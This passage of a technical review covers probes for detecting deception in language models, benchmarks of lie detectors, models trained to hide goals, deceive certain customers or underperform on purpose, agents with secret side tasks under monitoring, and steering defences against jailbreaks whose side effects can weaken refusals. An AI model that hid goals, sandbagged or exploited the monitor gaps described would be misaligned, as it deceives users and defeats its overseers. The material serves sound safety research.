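The game also showed that probe scores are hard to compare between models. A score of 3 is alarming if a model's ordinary chats average 0 and rarely exceed 1, but normal if they average 3. An innocent model called Maple looked suspicious because the auditors used a small set of harmless conversations as their baseline. It no longer did when researchers later used a larger and more varied set. A developer should therefore calibrate a probe on varied conversations with the model under test. Even this calibration is uncertain for a model that may be deceptive, because some of the supposedly honest conversations may contain deception.

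### The newest benchmarks

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector for three families of models. The *aletheia retrospective* describes the results from the perspective of EleutherAI, one of the leading teams. On the easier of two datasets, one of the organisers' probes had an AUROC of 0.989 on Qwen and 0.479 on Nemotron. On the harder dataset, the organisers' probes scored between 0.46 and 0.71. All five linear probes EleutherAI tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. Its best text-only detector averaged 0.926, and adding information from inside the model raised that to 0.945. The text detector worked mainly by having a small model check the facts, which can expose a false claim about geography but not a hidden goal.

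*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes training separate probes for different kinds of lie. Some of its results come from running every probe on a dataset and reporting the best result. They show what a perfect choice of probe could achieve, but an operator has to choose a probe before knowing what kind of lie the model will tell.

The most encouraging results come from using far more data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a dataset in which half the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. They avoided most of the labelling problem by using lies that contradict either something earlier in the same transcript or a well-known fact. They then tested the probes on cases where the transcript doesn't show whether the model is lying, and on agents with a secret task.

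| Test | How the team established the truth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to carry out a secret side task | A language model labelled each action | 0.987 for the best probe |
| Models developed in China, on politically sensitive questions | A language model without the same censorship judged the answers | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Eight models trained to hide a goal | The team knew the goal, and a language model judged each denial | 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908 |

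The agent test is the closest to practical monitoring. The best text monitor, which had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, scored 0.977. The gap between probes and text monitors was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. The harmless examples included steps that an agent took before it began its side task, which made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting the secret instruction. But these agents were following instructions to misbehave, and the team set the thresholds on the test data, so performance in deployment would probably be lower.

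The political test left out every answer that the judge found neither clearly true nor clearly false, which made the test easier. On the hidden goals, a simpler method, with a median AUROC of 0.913, did about as well as the probe. The team asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit lying, before it generated an answer.

Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found that detection was close to chance. The new probes had more training data and could combine information from many layers and tokens. The test was also easier because it kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning and used AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. The improvement is probably real, but comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how large it is.

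The lowest score, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation may well be right, but the case also illustrates the labelling problem, because when the probe and the label disagree, either could be wrong.

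### Adding and removing a direction

None of these scores shows that a model uses the signal that the probe reads. Researchers can test this in two ways. They can add the probe's direction to the activations, as in steering, and see whether the behaviour appears. If it does, the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour under those conditions. They can also remove the direction and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer, which would make the direction necessary for at least part of it:

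h' = h − (h·u)u

Here u is the direction scaled to a length of 1. If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2, and removing the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along u, so a linear probe that uses only that direction gives the same output for every activation treated this way.

Both tests need a comparison with random directions at the same layer, because any large change can disrupt a model. When researchers add a random direction, it should have the same vector length as the direction being tested. SIEVE, a procedure proposed by an independent developer, combines these tests with a check that the probe beats simple features such as text length. If a test is missing or fails, SIEVE gives the weaker verdict.

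The developer tried SIEVE on a direction already known to control refusal. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 percentage points. Adding it raised refusals to 98%, at least 34 points more than any comparison direction. But subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, and subtracting one comparison direction changed it by 17, so the refusal direction did not get SIEVE's top grade. SIEVE rated the evidence on Apollo's deception probe insufficient because no steering results were available. SIEVE takes the probe as given, so it would not detect whether a team had inflated the probe's score by using the test data to choose the best layer.

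A separate experiment from April 2026 shows why testing a direction only by adding it is not enough. An independent researcher extracted directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from four families of models. Adding the directions changed behaviour as expected, but removing them often did not. In Gemma 2, removing one refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 3 points instead of lowering it. That direction was the difference between the averages of two groups, so it also contained whatever else differed between them, such as formality or length. After the researcher corrected for the largest such difference, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

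The researcher turned this into a necessity check that chooses between the plain and corrected directions and flags the chosen one if removing it has no clear effect. In 22 test cases, the check identified all 17 true causal directions and flagged the 5 false ones. This evidence is limited because the researcher set the check's cut-off on the same 22 cases, and none of them involved strategic deception. Removing a direction can also produce a false negative, since later parts of a model may rebuild the missing signal.

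In Nguyen and colleagues' study of evaluation awareness, probes detected the property, but steering along their directions had little effect on the model's behaviour. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829. For later experiments, the team chose one that scored 0.816 but worked better on other datasets. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6% when prompted to underperform. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about 2 percentage points. Adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The best SAE feature recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so general disruption may explain much of that effect.

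Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model didn't use its awareness of being in a test to underperform. This is plausible because the model had been instructed to underperform. But they tried only two steering strengths in each direction, so the steering may have been too weak to show an effect. Either way, the result is little evidence of how well the probe detects evaluation awareness, because detection is a different task from steering.

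Measuring what a model reports about deception is also a poor substitute for measuring how often it deceives. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama 3.1 8B towards deception, the model became more likely to call a transcript deceptive, but its own replies hardly changed, by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The direction that detected deception best was not the one that steered best. Bajwa and Poesio scored only 24 replies per setting and did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so they could have missed small effects.

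### When a correlated signal is enough

A deception detector, like a misuse detector, can be useful even if the direction it reads doesn't cause the deception. It stops being useful when that direction no longer correlates with deception, so the decisive test is whether the correlation holds when conditions change.

Developers can make such changes deliberately by deleting tags and instructions that reveal the answer, comparing honest and deceptive text from the same model, and repeating the test on a new model version. They can also hold back whole types of lie from training. Anthropic collected lies in 12 settings, trained detectors on half of the types and tested them on the rest, which was a much harder test than a random split of the same examples would have been.

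Causal evidence gives a reason to expect the correlation to last, because a signal that a model needs in order to deceive can't disappear while the deception continues. But deception may have no single mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without a component for that attack, because each move comes from a general search. A direction necessary for one kind of lie may be absent from another. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, in ways that make a probe fail. *Avoiding AI Deception* examines this risk for lie detectors used during training.

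How much this matters depends on the claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't have a certain goal. A correlated signal can be enough for the weak hope, and the agent results suggest it already is for some kinds of monitoring. The strong hope requires confidence in a low score, even in untested conditions.

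A low probe score can mislead an auditor. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to steer paying business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When it described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The model may not have had the goal of steering free users, in which case the probe was right both times. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would still have cleared it, even though it deceived business customers.

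## Testing whether steering fixes the target problem

Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), a jailbreak defence from Apple and ETH Zurich, is a good case for working through a test of steering, because its paper reports drawbacks as well as benefits and because an earlier attempt at something similar went badly.

### How CC-Delta chooses what to change

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play about a character with no rules. The words of the request stay the same, but the surrounding text changes how the model processes them. CC-Delta is designed to find that change and reverse it.

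Assogba and colleagues ran each model on pairs of prompts, one with the harmful request alone and one with the same request inside a jailbreak. They passed the activations through an SAE and kept only the tokens that belonged to the request. For each feature they then calculated:

d = average activation in the plain request − average activation of the same words inside the jailbreak

A positive d means the jailbreak suppressed the feature. The team discarded features that differed in more than 95% of pairs, since those probably reflected the jailbreaks' formatting. It tested the rest with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences lean consistently in one direction. If jailbreaks changed nothing, testing 65,000 features at the usual 5% level would still produce about 3,250 apparent effects, so the team applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries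 to 5%.

The surviving features are ranked by the size of their median difference divided by the standard deviation. For example, if feature A has differences of 2, 3, 3 and 4 over four pairs, and feature B has 1, 1, 9 and 9, B has the larger median difference (5 against 3), but A ranks higher (about 4.2 against 1.25) because its differences vary less.

While the model runs, CC-Delta adds the average difference Δ, multiplied by the steering strength α, to each of the top *n* features:

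z' = z + αΔ

If α = 2, feature A goes up by 6. The method then decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the SAE's errors don't disturb the model.

The team deliberately ignored labels when picking features, and many of the features it picked had unexpected ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of the top 25 include freedom of speech, musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Jailbreaks suppressed all 25, and 19 never fired on the request once it was inside a jailbreak. The team also tried 13 SAEs of varying sparsity on Gemma models and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality reliably predicted how well the steering worked.

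### What the trial found

The trial used twelve fixed jailbreaks and 808 harmful requests, half for building the defence and half for testing it. Six of the jailbreaks wrap the request in other text, and six rewrite it, for instance as an appeal to expert authority. CC-Delta requires the original request to appear word for word in the jailbreak prompt, so the team built the defence from five of the wrapping jailbreaks and held out the other seven jailbreaks.

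Two automatic graders rate how harmful the answers are, and the safety score is 100 minus the average rating. A score of 70 therefore means an average harmfulness of 30, not that 70% of attacks failed. Utility is the average of scores for general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test), instruction following (IFEval) and fluency. The team judged fluency on answers to the plain harmful requests, not on ordinary conversations.

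The table gives safety first and utility second. "10-point limit" means the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility scores by more than 10 points. "Ordinary steering" uses the difference between average activations, without an SAE.

| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
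| Reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Ordinary steering, 10-point limit | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| CC-Delta, 10-point limit | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| CC-Delta, no limit | 99.6 / 32.4 | 98.9 / 21.9 | 99.3 / 31.2 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

With the 10-point limit, CC-Delta removed between a fifth and just over a third of the measured harm. This effect is real but falls far short of the target in the invented statement of intended use, which was to cut successful attacks by three-quarters.

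The last row shows near-perfect safety scores, but the fluency score had fallen to zero on Llama and the larger Gemma model. Gibberish counts as safe because an attacker can't use it. Llama still scored 64.4 on MMLU at this setting, compared with 68.2 normally. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a complete loss of fluency, and "preserves MMLU" is weak evidence that users will get good answers from a steered model.

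At the milder setting, the main loss was in instruction following, which fell from 65.7 to 56.4 on the smaller Gemma model, from 81.1 to 71.9 on the larger one, from 84.5 to 77.7 on Llama and from 80.2 to 72.8 on Qwen. Assogba and colleagues found that instruction following fell almost linearly as safety rose. One possible explanation is that jailbreaks partly exploit a model's willingness to do as it is told, and CC-Delta may reduce that willingness in general. But the reminder prompt improved safety by 6 to 11 points with almost no loss of instruction following, so gains of that size don't require this trade-off.

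Retraining sometimes did better than steering. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed, gave Qwen a safety score of 79.5 and a utility score of 83.1, both better than CC-Delta's scores with the 10-point limit. But the same training cut Llama's utility to 35.9. It also used about twice as much data.

CC-Delta's best result is on held-out attacks, which weren't used to build it. On these, it had a better trade-off than ordinary steering for all four models, but ordinary steering did better on familiar attacks for the larger Gemma model. The evaluation also included PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a language model reads the target's answers and revises its prompt up to twenty times. The table gives safety scores under PAIR.

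| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | Ordinary steering, 25-point limit | OpenAI moderation filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 39.4 |

CC-Delta clearly beats ordinary steering here, but an off-the-shelf filter beats CC-Delta on every model unless the operator accepts a loss of more than 10 points somewhere. The filter also does better on the twelve fixed attacks, with safety scores of 78.9 to 84.3. The paper assigns the filter the same utility as the undefended model, which assumes that the filter never blocks a harmless prompt. An operator would need to know the filter's false positive rate before choosing.

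### Why an earlier attempt did so much damage

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 SAE features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then held each feature in turn at a value of 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts. For the main experiments, they used the feature that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

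| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model got the knowledge and maths questions wrong rather than refusing them, and it started favouring answer C. Running the SAE without steering barely changed the scores, so the damage came from forcing up the feature's activation. Doing the same to an unrelated philosophy feature could cause even more damage, and led the model to say that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

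Assogba and colleagues explain the difference mainly by how the two teams chose features. CC-Delta needs tens to hundreds of features, each shifted by a measured amount, while the earlier work steered with one or two. CC-Delta also selects features that change under a jailbreak rather than features that are active during a refusal. Assogba and colleagues add that earlier teams may have trusted feature labels too much, but this doesn't fit O'Brien and colleagues, who picked features by their effect on refusals.

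The earlier team's choice of feature probably explains some of the damage. The team's second-best feature, also held at 12, raised refusals of harmful prompts to 79.1% and of harmless ones to only 19.5%, and the maths score stayed at 76.9%. By selecting for the largest target effect, the team had chosen the feature with the worst side effects. The two papers also differ in layer and SAE, and MMLU is the only measure of general performance they share. Both include Llama 3.1 8B, but neither tests both methods under the same conditions, so the cause is still unknown.

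### What to check in a steering result

A response curve shows how the target effect and the costs change with steering strength. O'Brien and colleagues published one for a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Feature held at | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
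| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

As steering strength increases, refusals of harmful prompts rise smoothly, but the maths score drops sharply between 2.5 and 3. At 1.5, steering adds 13 points of correct refusals and about 4 points of wrong ones, without harming maths. The main text reports only 2.5, which makes steering look worse than it needs to be. The main text also gives a wrong-refusal rate of 60.65% on a second set of harmless prompts, while the appendix gives 8.00%. The larger number is the maths score, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column.

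The curve also depends on the attack. On Phi-3 Mini, holding the main feature at 4 lowered PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%, and reducing it to 10% required a value of 12. Holding two features at 4 cut the success rate of GCG, which appends computer-generated strings to a prompt, from 54% to 13% without hurting maths performance. But the team generated those strings against unsteered models, so an attacker who targeted the steered model might do better. An operator needs a curve for each kind of attack it expects, and should choose a steering value well away from any sharp drop in the curve.

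The operator then has to choose a setting before the final test. If 50 equally good settings each had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one would look about 2.2 points better than it was. O'Brien and colleagues selected their features using prompts from the same test set on which they later reported results. Assogba and colleagues mention validation data only for choosing the layer, so they may have used the test results to choose the steering strengths. That would favour CC-Delta slightly, because it has two settings to tune (strength and number of features), while ordinary steering has one and the reminder prompt has none. CC-Delta's 0.4-point lead over ordinary steering on the larger Gemma model could easily be noise.

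The next control is steering with random directions, as in the medical experiment, and it matters even more when gibberish counts as safe. With no limit on damage, all three activation-based methods in the Apple paper scored above 97 for safety on every model, which suggests that almost any strong enough push would score well. The paper doesn't report results for a random vector of the same length. It shows on Llama that dropping either the word matching or the statistical test makes the trade-off worse. This is good evidence that the selection matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect is general disruption. The 52-feature search on Phi-3 Mini comes closer to such a control because 39 of the features left refusals of harmful prompts within 10 points of the normal rate, so pushing any feature at all wasn't enough.

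The last check is whether a plain prompt would work as well as steering. On Llama, the reminder prompt scored higher on safety than CC-Delta with the 10-point limit (77.3 against 74.1) and did not reduce utility. On the other three models, CC-Delta was safer by 3 to 7 points but lost 4 to 6 points more utility. The reminder was a weak baseline, because the team drew it at random from a short list in which two versions also told the model to ignore its instructions. A carefully written prompt might well have closed the safety gap on those three models.

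### Steering against prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison on a much larger scale in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). Their suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models that CC-Delta used. The task was to make a model include a given concept in its answers, for up to 500 concepts. The team measured eleven kinds of side effect and ran each adjustable method at many strengths.

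Every activation steering method that had a larger target effect than the better prompt also caused more side effects on average. In one English test on the smaller model, the A-PSR method raised the concept score by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the prompt raised it by 0.96. But A-PSR also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. A-PSR had beaten prompting on a narrower score that combined only concept, relevance and fluency, so whether it did better than prompting depended on how many side effects the team counted.

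An average over eleven measures could hide a method that suits a particular operator, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the average with a million random sets of weights. When every weighting was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of cases no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When a few measures carried most of the weight, this fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. An operator that cares about only one or two side effects might therefore still find a steering method that works better than the prompt.

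This is strong evidence that prompting should be the default comparison, but it isn't conclusive for jailbreaks. Prompts are ideal for requesting a concept, whereas jailbreaks are designed to override prompts. The suite's SAE methods also used only one feature per concept and didn't include CC-Delta. Still, the Apple results with the 10-point limit fit the same pattern. CC-Delta had a larger effect than the reminder on three models, but worse side effects on all four.

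Steering only some replies could reduce that drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, when a classifier is unsure. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* describes a method that uses two gates to decide when to steer. The method increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. But a gate that misses an attack leaves the model unprotected, so operators have to test it as carefully as a misuse probe.

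### What the CC-Delta study supports

The study justifies a small, monitored trial on a model that the operator has tested itself, but not switching CC-Delta on for every user, mainly because a prompt or a filter may solve the same problem at lower cost. All four models it tested date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, so an operator of a current large model would have to gather almost all of the evidence itself.

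| Question for a deployment | What the study establishes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce harm from jailbreaks? | Yes, on four models and twelve fixed attacks, according to automatic graders | The operator's own model and traffic |
| Does it work on new attacks? | Better than ordinary steering on seven held-out attacks and PAIR | Skilled people who know about the steering; attacks computed against the steered model |
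| What does it cost ordinary users? | Lower instruction following; a test on 16,072 harmless prompts found that willingness to answer fell more slowly than instruction following | Maths, coding, long conversations and other languages |
| Is the strength well chosen? | A mostly smooth response over strength and number of features | Whether a setting fixed in advance does as well on new data |
| Is the effect specific to these features? | Both selection steps matter on Llama | Random directions of the same length |
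| Is it better than simpler options? | Mixed results against a reminder prompt; worse than a moderation filter at mild settings | A well-written prompt; the filter's false positives; steering combined with either |
| Does it survive a model update? | Nothing directly | The same vector on a later version |

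## Looking for side effects before release

Steering can have its intended effect, leave benchmark scores intact and still weaken a safeguard that nobody thought to test. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity, the degree to which steering changes only its target, into three levels:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and maths, stay the same.
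- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. If steering makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests, the model should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives attacks and other changes in the input.

Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. None had tested robust specificity, and only two had tested control specificity, one of them partially.

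### Where steering passed and failed

Goyal and Daumé ran two experiments, each with five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one, they tried to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether the model still refused harmful requests, with and without jailbreak text before the request.

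In the other, they tried to make models rely on a supplied document instead of their memory. Suppose the question is who won the 1994 US college basketball championship. The correct answer is Arkansas, but if the document names Duke as the winner, the model should answer Duke. It should still answer Arkansas if there is no document, or if the document is irrelevant and mentions only Kentucky's 1996 win.

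The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores are out of 100, and the changes show the range across the five methods.

| Test | Over-refusal: before | Change | Use of documents: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | 84 | +4 to +10 | 35 | +17 to +22 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55 | −8 to +3 | 55 | −27 to +7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 45 | +2 to +6 | 45 | −17 to +3 |
| Related behaviour | 97 | −10 to +1 | 49 | −6 to +3 |
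| Related behaviour with jailbreak text or an irrelevant document | 55 | −30 to −19 | 46 | −25 to −21 |

Most methods did little harm in every row of the table except the last, where all of them did badly. One method caused both of the large losses in knowledge and maths. In the over-refusal experiment, four of the 20 combinations of method and model also lost 7 to 10 points of safety on plain harmful requests. The paper describes the loss under jailbreaks on this model as 35% to 55%, but that is relative to the starting score of 55, so the loss is 19 to 30 points.

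The other models showed the same pattern. After steering, jailbreak text lowered their safety by 5 to 18 points. With an irrelevant document, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

One remedy is to include the behaviour worth keeping when building the vector, but this helped only slightly in Goyal and Daumé's tests on Llama. For the results above, they had already added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. Without those examples, the loss under jailbreaks was 27 to 32 points. A plot of the activations suggests the examples helped little because jailbreak text moves a harmful request close to the harmless ones, where the vector has learned to make the model comply. The plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions, so it supports this explanation without proving it.

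Steering a model against jailbreaks pushes it towards refusing, so the operator should expect it to refuse some harmless questions too. The operator should test whether the model still answers these, including in innocent role-play, long conversations and other languages.

### Harmless-looking vectors that weaken refusals

Goyal and Daumé were trying to make models refuse less, so it is not very surprising that some safeguards weakened. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering can weaken refusals even when the vector has no apparent connection with them. They steered models in random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models had refused. According to the revised paper of February 2026, the steered models gave harmful answers 1% to 13% of the time, depending on the model.

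SAE features were about as damaging as random directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, both led to harmful answers 4.6% of the time, although the team applied them at different layers. Of 1,000 features, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 to at least five. One of the most damaging features was labelled "brand identity", which a reviewer reading labels would probably have approved. A general knowledge test would not have revealed the problem either, since random steering at the strength used on Llama lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1%.

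The damage was also uneven. The worst feature affected 35 of the 100 requests, and features that broke refusals in one category of harm often failed to do so in another. A short test can therefore miss the damage. If a feature leads to harmful answers to 5 of the 100 requests, a team that tries ten of the 100 at random has a 58% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for nine behaviours, such as sycophancy and openness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50 percentage points.

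Without jailbreak text, the changes were typically below 15 points. With either of two simple jailbreaks, increases often exceeded 30 points. Knowledge and trivia scores mostly stayed within 5 points of normal, so the usual benchmarks would again not have revealed the problem. Each test used only 100 harmful requests and a single run, which makes small differences uncertain but can't explain the largest ones.

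Even steering a model's output format can make jailbreaks more successful. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect for vectors built from harmless examples to produce JSON, a common data format. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports it for a vector for shorter answers on Qwen 2.5 7B. That study also found that removing a small part of the vector could reduce the damage while keeping the intended effect, so operators don't always have to abandon a tool after a bad result.

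Side effects can also be beneficial. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark, measured 990 effects outside the steered target, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. But the harmful effects were larger and made up 84% of the sum of squared effects. If an operator averages all side effects into one score, several small gains could hide a serious loss.

### A map of 67 behaviours

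These studies mostly looked for side effects that the researchers already suspected. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, cautious use of numbers and refusal of borderline requests, and measured how steering one affected the others in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

The team built a vector for each of 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt encouraged the behaviour and the other suppressed it. Only 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. The team steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from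 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the team then calculated how much the score of one changed as the steering strength of the other increased.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. One reason is that many behaviours change together. A single pattern, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation. A vector that makes a model elaborate more also tends to make it give more examples, suggestions and explanations. Answer length alone explains at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the team removed the main pattern.

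The experiment could also typically detect effects as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest effect on the smallest model exceeded one point.

In a small control test by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. This seems to conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' results, but the two teams used different models, steering strengths and measures. Ong and colleagues averaged scores over ordinary and borderline prompts, whereas Korznikov and colleagues counted individual harmful answers. A vector could barely change the average and still make the model comply with a few requests it would otherwise refuse, so an operator has to check both the average and the individual answers.

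The scores depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model's scores largely matched the judge's, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, agreement with the judge met the team's own standard for only four. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single score. The study also did not test jailbreaks.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

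One shortcut is to compare vectors before steering. Researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a vector for politeness resembles one for flattery, for example, researchers might expect steering towards politeness to increase flattery.

In Ong and colleagues' data, this kind of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, but steering towards A can increase B while steering towards B reduces A. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough, plausibly because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer full of caveats covers less of the topic. Among pairs with significant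 effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, which no symmetric measure can predict.

Researchers disagree about whether a vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts how much it damages refusals. Li and colleagues found that it does. Under one of their jailbreaks, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in vectors' effects in five of six models. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no similarity between their damaging SAE features and the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between vectors' similarity to that direction and their effect on refusals.

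The difference may come from the tests. Li and colleagues used nine vectors per model and measured jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues used about 50 and measured refusals of borderline requests. But when Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors, the average effect on attack success fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so most of the effect must have come from something else, such as other directions involved in refusal. An operator should first test vectors that strongly oppose the refusal direction against jailbreaks, but vectors with little similarity to it still need the same test.

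### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method takes account of what happens to a vector inside the model. It uses only ordinary answers, between about 1,300 and 2,000 per model, with no steering. From these the team trained a probe for each behaviour at a later layer. It also fitted a map W, a table of numbers that estimates the later activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast for steering A and measuring B is:

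effect of A on B ≈ (W v_A)·r_B

Here v_A is the steering vector for A and r_B is the list of weights in the probe for B. Suppose v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), which have a similarity of 0.6 in either order. The map turns them into (1, 1) and (0.6, 1.4), and the probes are r_A = (3, −2) and r_B = (0, 1). The predicted effect of A on B is then 0 + 1 = +1, and the predicted effect of B on A is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1. The method can predict opposite signs because it uses one vector to cause a behaviour and a different one to detect it.

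The team withheld the measured side effects of some behaviours and tested whether the method could predict them. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But plain cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on the same kind of test, and the difference was too small to be clear on any one model. The method's main practical advantage is that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

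The method is worse at finding the largest effects. Its top tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of them. An operator can use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but should not skip a test because the forecast is low.

### Choosing what to score

The plan below combines ideas from these studies and applies them to the invented example in the earlier statement of intended use, a steering defence against jailbreaks about explosives.

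| Level | Behaviour to score | Prompts to use |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated abilities | Fluency, maths, coding and factual accuracy, in English and Spanish | Ordinary chats and benchmarks that require written answers |
| Related behaviour | Answering harmless chemistry and safety questions; following instructions; refusing other harmful requests, such as help with fraud | Pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on similar subjects |
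| Related behaviour under changed conditions | The same behaviours during role-play, long conversations and jailbreaks | Versions unlike those used to build the vector |

Yang and colleagues group side effects into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. Checking a list of possible side effects against these groups is a quick way to spot gaps. The test prompts also need to give each behaviour a chance to appear. A maths benchmark, for example, would not reveal whether a model notices missing information or shows empathy. Ong and colleagues tested the first with "Book me a flight" and the second with an angry customer's message.

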